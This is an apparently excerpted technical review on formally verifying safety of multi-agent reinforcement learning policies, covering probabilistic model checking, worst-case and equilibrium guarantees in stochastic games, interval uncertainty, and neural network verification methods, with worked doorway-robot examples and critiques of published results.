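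### Checking a learned policy

A neural network policy takes a state and returns an action or action probabilities. To build the induced chain, the checker starts in the initial state, queries the network, and adds every state that can follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. For a Markov game with independent policies, it queries every agent's network in the same state and multiplies the agents' action probabilities.

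The checker uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers affects only the time each query takes, and there is no need to replace the network with a simpler model such as a decision tree. The open-source tool COOL-MC builds chains in this way and passes them to Storm. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a learned treatment policy in a model based on about 17,000 patient records. Building only the states that a policy reaches can make the check possible even when the full model is too large.

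If the policy randomises, the checker has to include every action the policy might choose. A faster method follows only the most probable action, and it can miss unsafe behaviour completely. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compared the two methods on a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber. The faster method gave a collision probability of 0, while the full check gave 1. The full check took 1,313 seconds instead of 146.

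For example, if each robot in the doorway game Waits with probability 0.51, its most probable action is Wait. In the fast version, no robot ever moves, so the computed crash probability is 0, whereas the true probability is about 0.049.

Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions, and policies that use only the current state. If an agent has memory, each state of the chain must include the contents of that memory, which increases the number of states.

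### A test with several learned agents

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies the method to games in which trained agents take turns. Each state records whose turn it is, and a small wrapper program sends the state to that agent's network. The four environments are a Pokémon battle, tic-tac-toe, a coin-collecting game for three agents on a 4 × 4 grid, and a bandit game in which each agent repeatedly chooses between two options with different risks. The table shows some of the results.

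| Environment | Event | Probability | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 20 hit points | Agent 1 uses its healing item | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
| Pokémon, full battle | Agent 1 wins | No result | Unknown | Over 24 h |
| Tic-tac-toe | Agent 2 marks three cells in a given order | 1 | 18 | 0.5 s |
| Coin collecting | Agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Bandit, 25 agents | Agent 1 loses | 0 | 50 | 5 s |
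| Bandit, 100 agents | Agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 s |

The coin collectors had learned to earn rewards but still collided in 36% of runs. Gross did not try to train near-optimal agents, so that figure is weak evidence of how safe a well-trained team would be. The check still found a serious problem in a chain of only 199 states.

Gross also tried to check the whole games, with every possible action included. This check ran out of memory on the Pokémon endgame with 20 hit points, a model with 31.5 million states. In the bandit game, it handled at most 23 agents, while the learned-policy method handled more than 100. However, the whole-game check solves a harder problem, because it covers every policy the agents could follow. The smaller chain covers only the policies Gross trained, so further training would require a new check.

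The method followed only each agent's most probable action, so its results are exact only for agents that always take that action. It could not check expected rewards, because the combined policy did not record which agent received which reward. The time needed to query the networks also limited the method. The time per state rose from about 0.1 seconds with 25 bandit agents to about 3 seconds with 100.

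### How quickly the states multiply

A robot on a 20 by 20 grid can be in 400 positions, so $n$ robots have $400^n$ combinations of positions. Two robots have 160,000, three have 64 million, and five have about 10¹³. Storing one 8-byte number for each five-robot combination would take about 80 terabytes, even without tracking batteries, cargo or doors. In the flag-collecting game of El Mqirmi and colleagues, going from one agent to three raises the number of states from about 15,000 to about 820 million.

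Some reductions leave the answer unchanged, such as keeping only the states that the given policy can reach from the starting state. If each of the five robots follows a fixed route of 30 cells, and the only uncertainty is how far along it has got, there are at most 30⁵, or about 24 million, combinations of positions.

Merging states that behave identically is also exact. The doorway calculation already does this by treating "left robot through, right robot alone" and "right robot through, left robot alone" as one state. This merger preserves the probability of a crash but loses information needed to calculate the left robot's chance of getting through. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of merging to remove 95% of the states from a model of a children's board game. The tutorial also stores the model's 44,954 transitions in a compressed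 graph called a decision diagram, which has only 946 nodes. This saves memory without removing any states.

Other reductions, such as following only the most probable action or using a coarser grid, give approximations. On a coarser grid, two robots in the same cell may or may not be touching. An approximation can still support a guarantee if it is known not to understate the risk. In the flag-collecting game, for example, the chance that a camera catches a robot between one hall and one room ranges from 0.06 to 0.18, depending on how the robot moves. El Mqirmi and colleagues use the higher figure when they check safety, so their simplified model overstates the risk. They also prove that results in a fragment of PCTL carry over from the simplified game to the original. If an engineer simplifies a model by hand without such a proof, the model may omit the states in which the robots collide.

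## Checking safety when other agents may act differently

The exact check in the previous section covers one joint policy, but the other agents may not follow it. A guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on which of their policies it covers.

- A **fixed-policy guarantee** holds if every agent keeps to its checked policy. The calculation uses the induced Markov chain. If both doorway robots Go half the time, the crash probability is 0.05.
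- A **worst-case guarantee** holds whatever the other agents do. The calculation fixes one agent's policy and looks for the most dangerous response to it. If the left robot Goes half the time, the result is 0.08.
- An **equilibrium guarantee** holds if the agents pursue their own goals and settle on a Nash equilibrium. The calculation finds the equilibrium and then checks its induced chain. If both robots are free to choose, both Go and the result is 0.16.

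If only the right robot is free to choose, its best reply to a robot that Goes half the time is to Go, which gives 0.08 again. Here the best reply is also the most dangerous one. In other games, an agent might have to accept a lower payoff to cause a violation, and checking the worst case is then a stricter test than checking the equilibrium.

### The worst response to a fixed policy

Once agent $i$'s policy is fixed, its random choices become part of the environment. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, give the formula for two players. With $a_{-i}$ for the joint action of all the other agents, the transition probabilities become

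$$P^{\pi_i}(s'\mid s,a_{-i})=\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

This is a Markov decision process in which the other agents make all the remaining decisions. Unsafe states have a violation probability of 1, and in every other state the opponents pick the joint action that makes a violation most likely:

$$x(s)=\max_{a_{-i}}\sum_{s'}P^{\pi_i}(s'\mid s,a_{-i})\,x(s')$$

The worst-case probabilities are the smallest non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations. Value iteration from 0 approaches them.

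Suppose the left robot Goes with probability $q$ whenever both robots are at the door. If the right robot Goes, they crash with probability $0.16q$, and otherwise at least one of them gets through, so no later crash is possible. If the right robot Waits, the two are back at the door with probability $0.8(1-q)$. The worst-case probability therefore satisfies

$$x=\max\{\,0.16q,\ 0.8(1-q)\,x\,\}$$

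Waiting can only lower the right robot's chance of causing a crash, so its most dangerous response is to Go at once, which makes the crash probability x = 0.16q. With q = ½, x is 0.08. To guarantee that x is at most 0.05, the left robot must Go with probability at most 0.05/0.16 = 5/16. Going less often also lowers its own chance of getting through.

The guarantee covers opponents that remember the whole history or randomise, because neither ability helps them in a finite Markov decision process of this kind. The guarantee can be much stricter than normal operation requires. If both robots choose Go with probability 5/16, they crash in about 2.5% of runs, which is half the budget.

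However, the 0.05 guarantee holds only if the right robot cannot see the left robot's choice before making its own. If it could, it would Go exactly when the left robot Goes and Wait otherwise. Against the 5/16 policy, the crash probability x would then satisfy x = 0.05 + 0.55x, so x would be about 0.11. To guarantee 0.05 against such an opponent, the left robot could Go with probability at most 1/12. An engineer should therefore check whether the real agents decide simultaneously or one can react to the other's first movement.

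With more agents, the calculation treats all the others as a single, perfectly coordinated opponent. The property must then cover only what the agent's own policy can affect. For example, two of three robots can crash into each other while the third stands still, so no policy for the third robot can guarantee that nobody crashes. That policy can only limit collisions involving the third robot.

### Finding a policy that is safe against anyone

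If nobody has chosen the agent's policy yet, the program has to search for the one with the best worst case. Safety alone makes the doorway search trivial, since a robot that always Waits never crashes. The useful question combines safety with progress. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, write such a question for two robots on a grid as

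$$\langle\!\langle \text{rbt}_1\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathsf{P}_{\max=?}\,[\,\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}^{\le 10}\ \text{goal}_1\,]$$

The answer is the highest probability with which the first robot can ensure reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing, no matter how the second robot behaves. The double brackets name the agents whose policy the program may choose. The notation comes from rPATL, a logic that extends PCTL to games. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, answers such queries. It handled only games in which agents take turns until version 3.0 added simultaneous choices.

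In the doorway game, the left robot can guarantee a 0.84 probability of getting through by always choosing Go. It doesn't need to randomise because Go is better than Wait whatever the other robot does. In other games, a predictable agent is easier to attack. Suppose two robots each choose between a wide door and a narrow one. They can crash only if they pick the same door, with probability 0.1 at the wide door and 0.3 at the narrow one.

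A robot that always uses the wide door faces a crash probability of up to 0.1. If it uses the wide door with probability $q$, an opponent can cause a crash with probability $0.1q$ at the wide door or $0.3(1-q)$ at the narrow one. The robot wants to make the larger of these as small as possible:

$$\text{minimise } w \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.1q\le w,\quad 0.3(1-q)\le w,\quad 0\le q\le 1$$

The solution is q = ¾ and w = 0.075. Randomising cuts the robot's worst-case risk by a quarter, because the opponent has to pick a door without knowing which one the robot will use.

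This choice is a **matrix game**: two players act once, simultaneously, and what one gains the other loses. A linear program like the one above solves it. For a game with many steps, PRISM-games solves one matrix game per state, over and over:

1. Give every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. In each undecided state, build a matrix with a row for each of the agent's actions and a column for each of the opponents' joint actions. Each entry is the average of the current values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
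3. Solve the matrix game, and make its value the state's new value.
4. Repeat from step 2.

For a property with a limit of $k$ steps, $k$ rounds give the exact answer. Without a step limit, the values approach the answer from below. Solving each matrix game also gives the action probabilities for that state, so the calculation produces a policy as well as a value.

A snowball game from Grobelna and colleagues shows the method at work. One player hides and wants to get home dry, and the other has a single snowball. If the first player runs while the second throws, the runner gets wet. If the first hides while the second throws, the snowball is gone and the first gets home. If the first runs while the second waits, the runner gets home, slips without moving, or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. If one hides and the other waits, nothing changes. With $V$ for the current value of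 the starting state, the matrix is

| | Second player throws | Second player waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First player runs** | 0 | 1/3 + V/3 |
| **First player hides** | 1 | V |

Starting from V = 0, value iteration gives 0.25, 0.357, 0.413 and 0.445, and the values approach the correct answer of 0.5.

The two-sided bounds from the previous section don't carry over directly. In the snowball game, an upper bound that starts at 1 stays at 1, because hiding while the other player waits leads back to the same state, whose assumed value is 1. Markov decision processes are simpler models with a similar problem, which tools can solve by removing such loops beforehand. For years, that approach did not work for games with simultaneous choices. One published stopping rule sometimes returned "upper bounds" below the true value, and another failed to converge on games with loops. Grobelna and colleagues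 provide the first correct rule. For questions without a step limit, the method of Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses the unreliable stopping test from the previous section.

The snowball game also has no best policy for the player who wants to get home. Without the slipping, a player who runs with probability 0.01 in each round gets home with probability at least 0.99, and a smaller chance of running raises this guarantee. But a player who never runs may stay hidden forever, so the player can guarantee any probability below 1 but not 1 itself. By contrast, an agent that only has to stay out of unsafe states always has a policy that achieves the best possible guarantee, and the policy needs no memory.

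### Assuming that the others pursue their own goals

A worst-case guarantee requires a policy to be safe against every possible response from other agents. This can rule out policies that would work well among agents with ordinary goals, such as drivers, most of whom don't want to crash. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, therefore give each side its own objective and compute a Nash equilibrium. Because a game can have several equilibria, they select a **social-welfare-optimal** one, which has the largest sum of payoffs.

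The procedure resembles the worst-case search, but each state now needs two payoff matrices, one for each side. The program finds the equilibria of this one-step game, keeps one with the largest total payoff, and uses its payoffs in the next round. The resulting policies form an equilibrium from every state, not just the starting one. In games without a step limit, exact equilibria may not exist, so the program looks for policies from which no agent can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

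Kwiatkowska and colleagues also require that, whatever the agents do, each objective is eventually settled with probability 1. The call-offs in the doorway game ensure this. Without them, two robots could Wait forever, and when a game can continue forever without settling an objective, value iteration may oscillate instead of converging. The original method divides the agents into two coalitions, and *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends it to more than two.

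A model's equilibria depend on the goals it gives the agents. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two users who share a radio channel and have enough energy for one transmission each. If both transmit at once, each message gets through with probability $q$. Users who only want their messages to arrive take turns, and both succeed with probability 1. If each user wants to be among the first to get a message through, both transmit immediately, and each succeeds only with probability $q$. An engineer who models the wrong goals can therefore get a favourable verification result for behaviour that the real agents have no reason to adopt.

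An equilibrium query in PRISM-games returns the sum of the two objectives, such as the two robots' probabilities of reaching their goals. To find the crash probability, an engineer can check the Markov chain induced by the policies that the tool produces.

That result applies only to the selected equilibrium. Suppose the crash probability in the doorway game is 0.25 instead of 0.16 when both robots Go. Waiting is now the better reply to a robot that Goes, and the game has at least three equilibria:

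| Equilibrium | Left robot gets through | Right robot gets through | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Goes, right Waits | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Left Waits, right Goes | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Each Goes with probability 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

A search for the largest total payoff selects one of the first two rows, where the robots never crash. But the robots could also end up in the equilibrium in the last row, where they crash in about one run in five and neither can do better by changing only its own policy. This could happen if the robots have different owners, since they may have no way to agree on who goes first.

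### Asking about some or all equilibria

**Rational verification** means checking whether any equilibrium satisfies a requirement, or whether all of them do, instead of selecting one equilibrium. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez et al., 2024) studies this problem for agents that each try to maximise the probability of a goal written in linear temporal logic. It considers only pure equilibria, in which agents never randomise, and requirements that must hold almost surely (with probability 1).

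No algorithm can decide in general whether some pure equilibrium satisfies a given formula almost surely. The proof needs only three agents and holds even if they take turns. An earlier proof needed nine agents, and Hyland and colleagues found problems in a later proof for five.

The proof builds a game that simulates a simple computer with two counters. One agent represents each counter's value by the number of times it goes round a loop. The other two agents can leave the game at any point, and the payoffs make it worthwhile for them to stay only if the loop counts match the computer's instructions exactly. An equilibrium that avoids the "halt" state with probability 1 exists if and only if the computer runs forever. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computer of this kind halts, so none can decide whether such an equilibrium exists.

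Limiting the agents' memory makes the question decidable. Hyland and colleagues consider three restrictions:

| Policies allowed | Does some equilibrium satisfy the formula? | Is a given joint policy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite or infinite memory | Undecidable | Decidable for finite memory, in doubly exponential time |
| Memory of past states but not of past actions | Undecidable | Decidable, in doubly exponential time |
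| Memory of limited size | Decidable, in polynomial space | Decidable, in polynomial space |
| No memory | Decidable, in polynomial space | Decidable, in polynomial space |

"Limited size" means at most $|S|^k$ memory states for a chosen $k$, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the game. In a game with 10 states and $k = 2$, each agent could have up to 100 memory states. The question is also decidable without such limits in games with no chance events and in two-player games where the players' goals are directly opposed.

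Checking a proposed joint policy is easier because the program doesn't have to search through combinations of policies. It calculates each agent's success probability and compares it with the probability that agent would achieve with its best response to the others. This test doesn't include safety budgets.

For safety, it is usually more useful to check whether *every* equilibrium satisfies the requirement. Hyland and colleagues do this by searching for an equilibrium that violates it with probability above 0. Limiting the agents' memory can make the search miss such an equilibrium, since agents with more memory may have more options. In one of their examples, the second agent has no chance of reaching its goal in any memoryless equilibrium. With a little memory, there is also an equilibrium in which both agents succeed with probability 1/3, because the first agent can threaten to punish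 the second for deviating.

A check restricted to pure equilibria can also miss unsafe behaviour. In the doorway game with a crash probability of 0.25, the robots never both choose Go in a pure equilibrium, so the check would find no crashes. But the game also has an equilibrium in which both robots randomise, and there they crash in 20% of runs.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The calculations so far use exact transition probabilities, but engineers usually estimate them from data. Suppose tests show only that the chance of a crash when both robots Go is between 0.12 and 0.20. Under the half-and-half policy, the violation probability is the crash chance divided by 3.2, so it lies between 0.0375 and 0.0625 instead of being exactly 0.05, and the policy may exceed the 5% budget. To keep the worst case within 5% against any opponent, the left robot must now Go with probability at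 most ¼ instead of 5/16.

He and Parker extend PRISM-games to **interval games**, which give a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. They add an imaginary player called nature, which picks the actual probabilities within those limits. In a worst-case check, nature sides with the opponents, so the problem still has two sides. For every state and joint action, the program finds nature's choice as follows:

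1. Give each possible next state its lowest allowed probability.
2. Sort the next states from the worst for the agent to the best.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

When both robots Go, the lower limits on the probabilities are 0.12 for a crash and 0.80 for getting through. The program assigns the remaining 0.08 to the crash, which raises its probability to 0.20. It then builds and solves the matrix game as before.

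Nature chooses separately for each state and joint action, which can make the result too cautious. If an icy floor makes one crossing more dangerous but another safer, nature can still pick the worst probability for both. The method also requires each interval to exclude 0 unless the transition is impossible, so an engineer who doesn't know whether a crash is possible can't enter a range from 0 to 0.20.

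When probabilities are uncertain, a game may have no robust equilibrium, which He and Parker define as a joint policy that remains an equilibrium for every allowed set of probabilities. The doorway game with a crash chance between 0.12 and 0.20 does have one, in which both robots Go. Even at 0.20, a robot earns 0.80 from either action when the other Goes, so it gains nothing by switching.

If the upper limit is 0.25, there is no robust equilibrium, because no joint policy is stable at both ends of the range. At 0.12, Going is always better, so the only equilibrium is for both robots to Go. At 0.25, a robot can raise its payoff from 0.75 to 0.80 by Waiting when the other Goes. An equilibrium still exists for every exact value in the range.

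He and Parker search for a robust equilibrium by adding nature as a third player, which chooses probabilities to minimise the sum of the agents' payoffs. Their program finds candidate equilibria and tests each one by calculating the most that either agent could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities. It discards candidates where this gain is too large, and stops if none remain. The probabilities that minimise total payoff may not maximise the violation probability, so a safety budget still needs a separate check.

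He and Parker tested the method on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, with a limit of two hours per check. Worst-case checks handled games with more than 2 million states and took at most twice as long as the same checks with exact probabilities. Equilibrium checks handled up to about 0.4 million states and often slowed down far more. For two robots on a 12 by 12 grid, a game with 20,450 states, one equilibrium check took 48 minutes, up from 9 seconds with exact probabilities. In these tests, the time depended more on the number of actions than on the number of states.

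Small errors in the transition probabilities can also have a large effect on the result. On the same grid, one robot could reach its goal within 12 steps without a crash with probability at least 0.52, whatever the other robot did. When He and Parker let each uncertain transition probability vary by 0.01 in either direction, this guaranteed minimum fell to 0.42.

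## Checking neural network policies

The exact check of a learned policy queries the network in every state the policy can reach. On a grid there are finitely many such states, but a real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite set of queries covers them all. Partial observation adds a second difficulty, because an agent that can't see the whole state usually needs a memory. In a recurrent neural network, this memory is a vector of real numbers that changes at every step, so the same drone in the same place can act differently depending on what it saw earlier.

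Researchers check only part of the network's behaviour, such as a single decision, or replace the network with a simpler model and check that instead.

### Checking a single decision

One-step verification establishes whether any input in a given region makes the network choose a forbidden action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the problem by a network $f$, a region $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of forbidden outputs. The policy fails if

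$$\exists\,x\in\mathcal{X}:\ f(x)\in\mathcal{Y}$$

The region is typically a small box around one sensor reading, to allow for noise. The check needs no model of the environment.

Suppose a doorway robot has a sensor whose reading $x$ lies between 0 and 1 whenever the other robot is close to the door, and the robot must not Go on any such reading. Its network chooses Go when the following score is positive, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0:

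$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-0.6$$

**Constraint solving** turns the network and the forbidden output into equations and inequalities, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear for each combination of these states. Here the first ReLU is on throughout the region. If the second is off, x is at most 0.5 and the score is x − 0.6. If the second is on, x is at least 0.5 and the score is 0.4 − x. The score is at most −0.1 in both cases, so the robot never chooses Go in this region. When a violating input does exist, the solver returns it, which helps engineers find the fault. But $n$ undecided ReLUs can produce $2^n$ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard.

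**Bound propagation** instead carries ranges through the network, layer by layer. In the example, both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1.6 and 0.4. This range is correct but too wide, because it doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x. Since it includes positive and negative scores, the result is inconclusive. To get tighter ranges, modern tools bound each neuron with linear functions of the input and split the region into smaller pieces until each piece gives a clear answer. One split at 0.5 is enough here, since it leads to the two linear formulas above. In the worst case, the number of pieces also grows exponentially.

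*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, came first, and NeuralSAT, which builds on constraint solving, came second. The test networks included an aircraft collision detector with 13,000 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. Architecture matters as well as size. Transformers are hard to verify, so the α,β-CROWN team gave the two vision Transformers it contributed to the tests only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Marzari and colleagues found that, on networks trained by reinforcement learning, bound propagation increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

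### From one decision to a whole run

A policy can pass a one-step check in every state and still be unsafe over a run. For example, a robot that drifts up to 1 cm towards a wall at each step meets a limit of 1 cm per step, but it can hit a wall 50 cm away after 50 steps. With several agents, there may be no forbidden individual action to check for, as in the doorway example, where Go is unsafe only if both robots choose it.

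One-step checks guarantee safety over a run if the agents can never leave the region where the checks hold. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) applies this idea to pairs of robots. Its program finds the relative positions from which the two networks could steer the robots into a collision at the next step. If all these positions are already collisions, robots that start apart can never collide. The program can't compute this set of positions exactly, so it encloses the set in a polygon and solves one optimisation problem for each side.

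In one test, Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples from an established collision-avoidance algorithm. The networks' mean squared error was only 0.001, but the check flagged an unsafe region in 11 seconds, and simulations confirmed collisions there. The average error was low even though the networks behaved dangerously in particular positions.

They also ran the check on ten agents, and each of the 45 pairs took up to about 320 seconds. The optimisation lets the other eight agents be anywhere, so a pair's guarantee doesn't depend on a model of how those eight behave. The researchers had not trained the ten agents' networks, which had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, to avoid one another. The test therefore measures the check's speed but doesn't show that it can prove a realistic team of ten safe. The method also requires known linear dynamics and networks with piecewise-linear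 activations such as ReLU.

Other tools follow a whole region of starting states forward in time. Each step slightly overestimates where the system can be, and the overestimates accumulate. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. In each benchmark, neural networks control only one agent. On a spacecraft docking task, the simulated paths looked stable, but the region that the tool CORA computed "explodes over time", so its result was inconclusive. A different training method can make verification much faster. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

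If the policy randomises, the tool also has to bound the probability of each action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) divides the continuous states into polyhedra and calculates the lowest and highest probability of every action in each one. This produces a finite model with probability intervals, much like the interval games in the previous section. Solving it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

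The bound depends heavily on how finely the tool divides the states. On a cruise-control task with a horizon of 7 steps, Bacci and Parker obtained a bound of 0.62 in 29 minutes with a coarse division and 0.031 in 152 minutes with a finer one. Both bounds are valid, so a high bound doesn't mean that the policy is dangerous. Within a three-hour limit, they could check a single agent over horizons of only 6 to 20 steps.

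### Replacing the networks with decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, get much longer horizons by checking a substitute for the networks. Their main tests use five to seven drones that search for three fixed targets on a 20 by 20 grid, in runs of up to 200 steps. Each drone sees only its surroundings and can send one of 128 message codes to drones within a distance of 8 cells. The method has five steps:

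1. **Compute features.** A drone's raw observation contains 14 numbers. Trees that use only these match the network's action 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal instead compute 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from neighbours.
2. **Fit a decision tree for each drone.** A standard algorithm fits the tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. With five drones, each tree has about 1,800 branching points. On 20,000 other decisions, the trees choose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, a figure known as their fidelity. With seven drones it is 96.8%.
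3. **Translate the trees into PRISM.** A program rewrites every branching condition in whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. To allow for mistakes, the model sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one.
4. **Check the drones in pairs.** PRISM calculates each pair's collision probability. The pair's behaviour also depends on the other drones, so Farooq and Iqbal represent those by a random process estimated from 1,000 recorded runs.
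5. **Add up the pairs.** The union bound limits the team's collision probability to the sum over all pairs, of which there are 10 for five drones and 21 for seven.

The pairwise models have about 160,000 states each. The whole check takes 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

For five drones, Farooq and Iqbal report that the trees meet 16 of 18 PCTL properties, including all five safety limits. They then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes with five random seeds, to see whether the results carry over:

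| Property | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping the minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

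The count of 16 is doubtful. One property requires the drones to capture at least three targets with probability 0.70 or more. Another requires them to capture all the targets within 200 steps with probability 0.50 or more. There are only three targets and no run is longer than 200 steps, so both properties describe the same event. If its probability is 43.8%, both should fail, which would leave 15.

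That doesn't affect the collision result, but the definition of a collision does. Two drones collide only if they occupy the same cell at the same time, so two neighbouring drones can pass through each other and swap cells without it counting as a collision.

### The gap between the trees and the networks

The calculated probabilities apply to the trees, not to the networks that the drones run. If a tree and its network disagree in 2.1% of steps, and the disagreements are independent, the chance that a single drone has at least one disagreement in a 200-step run is 1 − 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 98.6%. After the first disagreement, the drone may end up in states that it would never have reached by following the tree.

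A different action does not necessarily cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound by adding the disagreement rate for every step to the trees' violation probability. For collisions, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They call the bound vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

They also found that only 7% of the disagreements occur within two cells of another drone. That is reassuring, but it still amounts to 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or about 0.29, such disagreements per drone in a full-length run. A team could easily have one in a typical run, so the low collision rate depends on what the networks do in those cases, which fidelity doesn't measure.

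The pairwise calculation also does not support Farooq and Iqbal's claim that, after allowing for error, the total remains "well below the 1% safety threshold". They allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points in each pair's collision probability, which adds up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven and already exceeds the threshold. Adding their estimate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%. Even for five drones, the same allowance gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%.

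The figure of 0.08 is how much the team's collision probability changed when the data used to model the other drones was halved. It isn't a proven upper bound on the error, because a flaw in the model itself could persist however much data was collected. On the other hand, 0.08 is almost twice the largest collision probability reported for any pair of the seven drones, 0.042%, so using it as the error for every pair may be far too pessimistic. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the team meets the limit.

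The evidence that the real networks are safe comes from the simulation, where their collision rate was 0.2%. In all six rows of the table, the trees performed slightly worse than the networks, so the check was conservative. The differences exceed the 95% margins that Farooq and Iqbal give, which suggests they aren't just sampling noise, but the same result isn't guaranteed for another team.

An engineer who only needs the collision rate could therefore skip the trees and simulate the networks. The trees offer rules that people can inspect and a model that can be rerun with other starting positions. But the simulations used random starting positions, so the trees' results for a new arrangement, such as all the drones starting in one corner, would have to be compared with the networks' again.

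Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the single estimates of the other drones' behaviour with intervals. They expect this would raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The intervals would account for uncertainty about those drones, but not for disagreements between the trees and the networks.

### Policies with memory

The drones' networks were recurrent, but the trees represent the past only through a few features, such as recent rewards. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) introduces RNN-ProVe, a method that checks the memory directly. It fixes a state of the environment and estimates how often the agent's possible memories would lead it to a forbidden action.

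The difficulty is that most memory vectors never occur. A vector is **feasible** in a given state if the policy could have reached that state with that memory, through some history of observations and actions. RNN-ProVe proceeds as follows:

1. During training, record which memory vectors occur in which states.
2. Train a second network, the feasibility classifier, to predict whether a vector is feasible in a given state.
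3. Draw random memory vectors and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy with each accepted vector and the current observation, and calculate the share that produce a forbidden action.

Two sample sizes determine the precision of the estimate. Let $N$ be the number of accepted vectors and $M$ the number of examples used to test the classifier. Marzari and Marchesini require

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{ver}})}{2\epsilon_{\text{ver}}^2},\qquad M\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{clf}})}{2\epsilon_{\text{clf}}^2}$$

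Each $\epsilon$ is a margin of error, and each $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. The total margin is the sum of the two margins and the classifier's measured error rate. For example, if the measured error rate is 1% and each $\epsilon$ is 2%, the total is 5%. To achieve this with 99.9% confidence, $N$ and $M$ must each be at least 10,368.

The table shows the results with a million random vectors per estimate. In the navigation tasks, one agent must avoid obstacles. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents must both push when they stand in front of a box.

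| Task | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 points |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 points |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | Not reported | 1.18% | ±1.76 points |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | Not reported | 1.73% | ±2.12 points |

The classifier matters. On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also determine exactly which memories were feasible. A slower method then gave 1.44%, close to RNN-ProVe's estimate, but took 223 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for RNN-ProVe once it had the classifier. On the largest navigation grid, the slower method did not finish in 45 minutes.

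The stated margins can be too narrow, because the proof adds the classifier's overall error rate directly to the margin for the accepted vectors. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time and accepted about 127,000 of the million random vectors. If its error rate was the same on those vectors, it misclassified about 16,400 of them. In the worst case, all of these were feasible vectors that lead to a collision and were wrongly rejected. The true share of feasible vectors that lead to a collision would then be about 12% instead of 0.79%, far outside the margin of 2.61 percentage points.

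The result also gives a memory that occurs in one run in a million the same weight as one that occurs in every run, so it is not the probability of a violation during a run.

### One agent at a time

For a team, RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately. Marzari and Marchesini count a violation if at least one agent has a feasible memory that makes it choose a forbidden action, and they report the share for the worst agent. This definition works for a yes-or-no answer when each agent has its own rule, such as staying in its lane, because the team can't break a rule if no agent can break its own.

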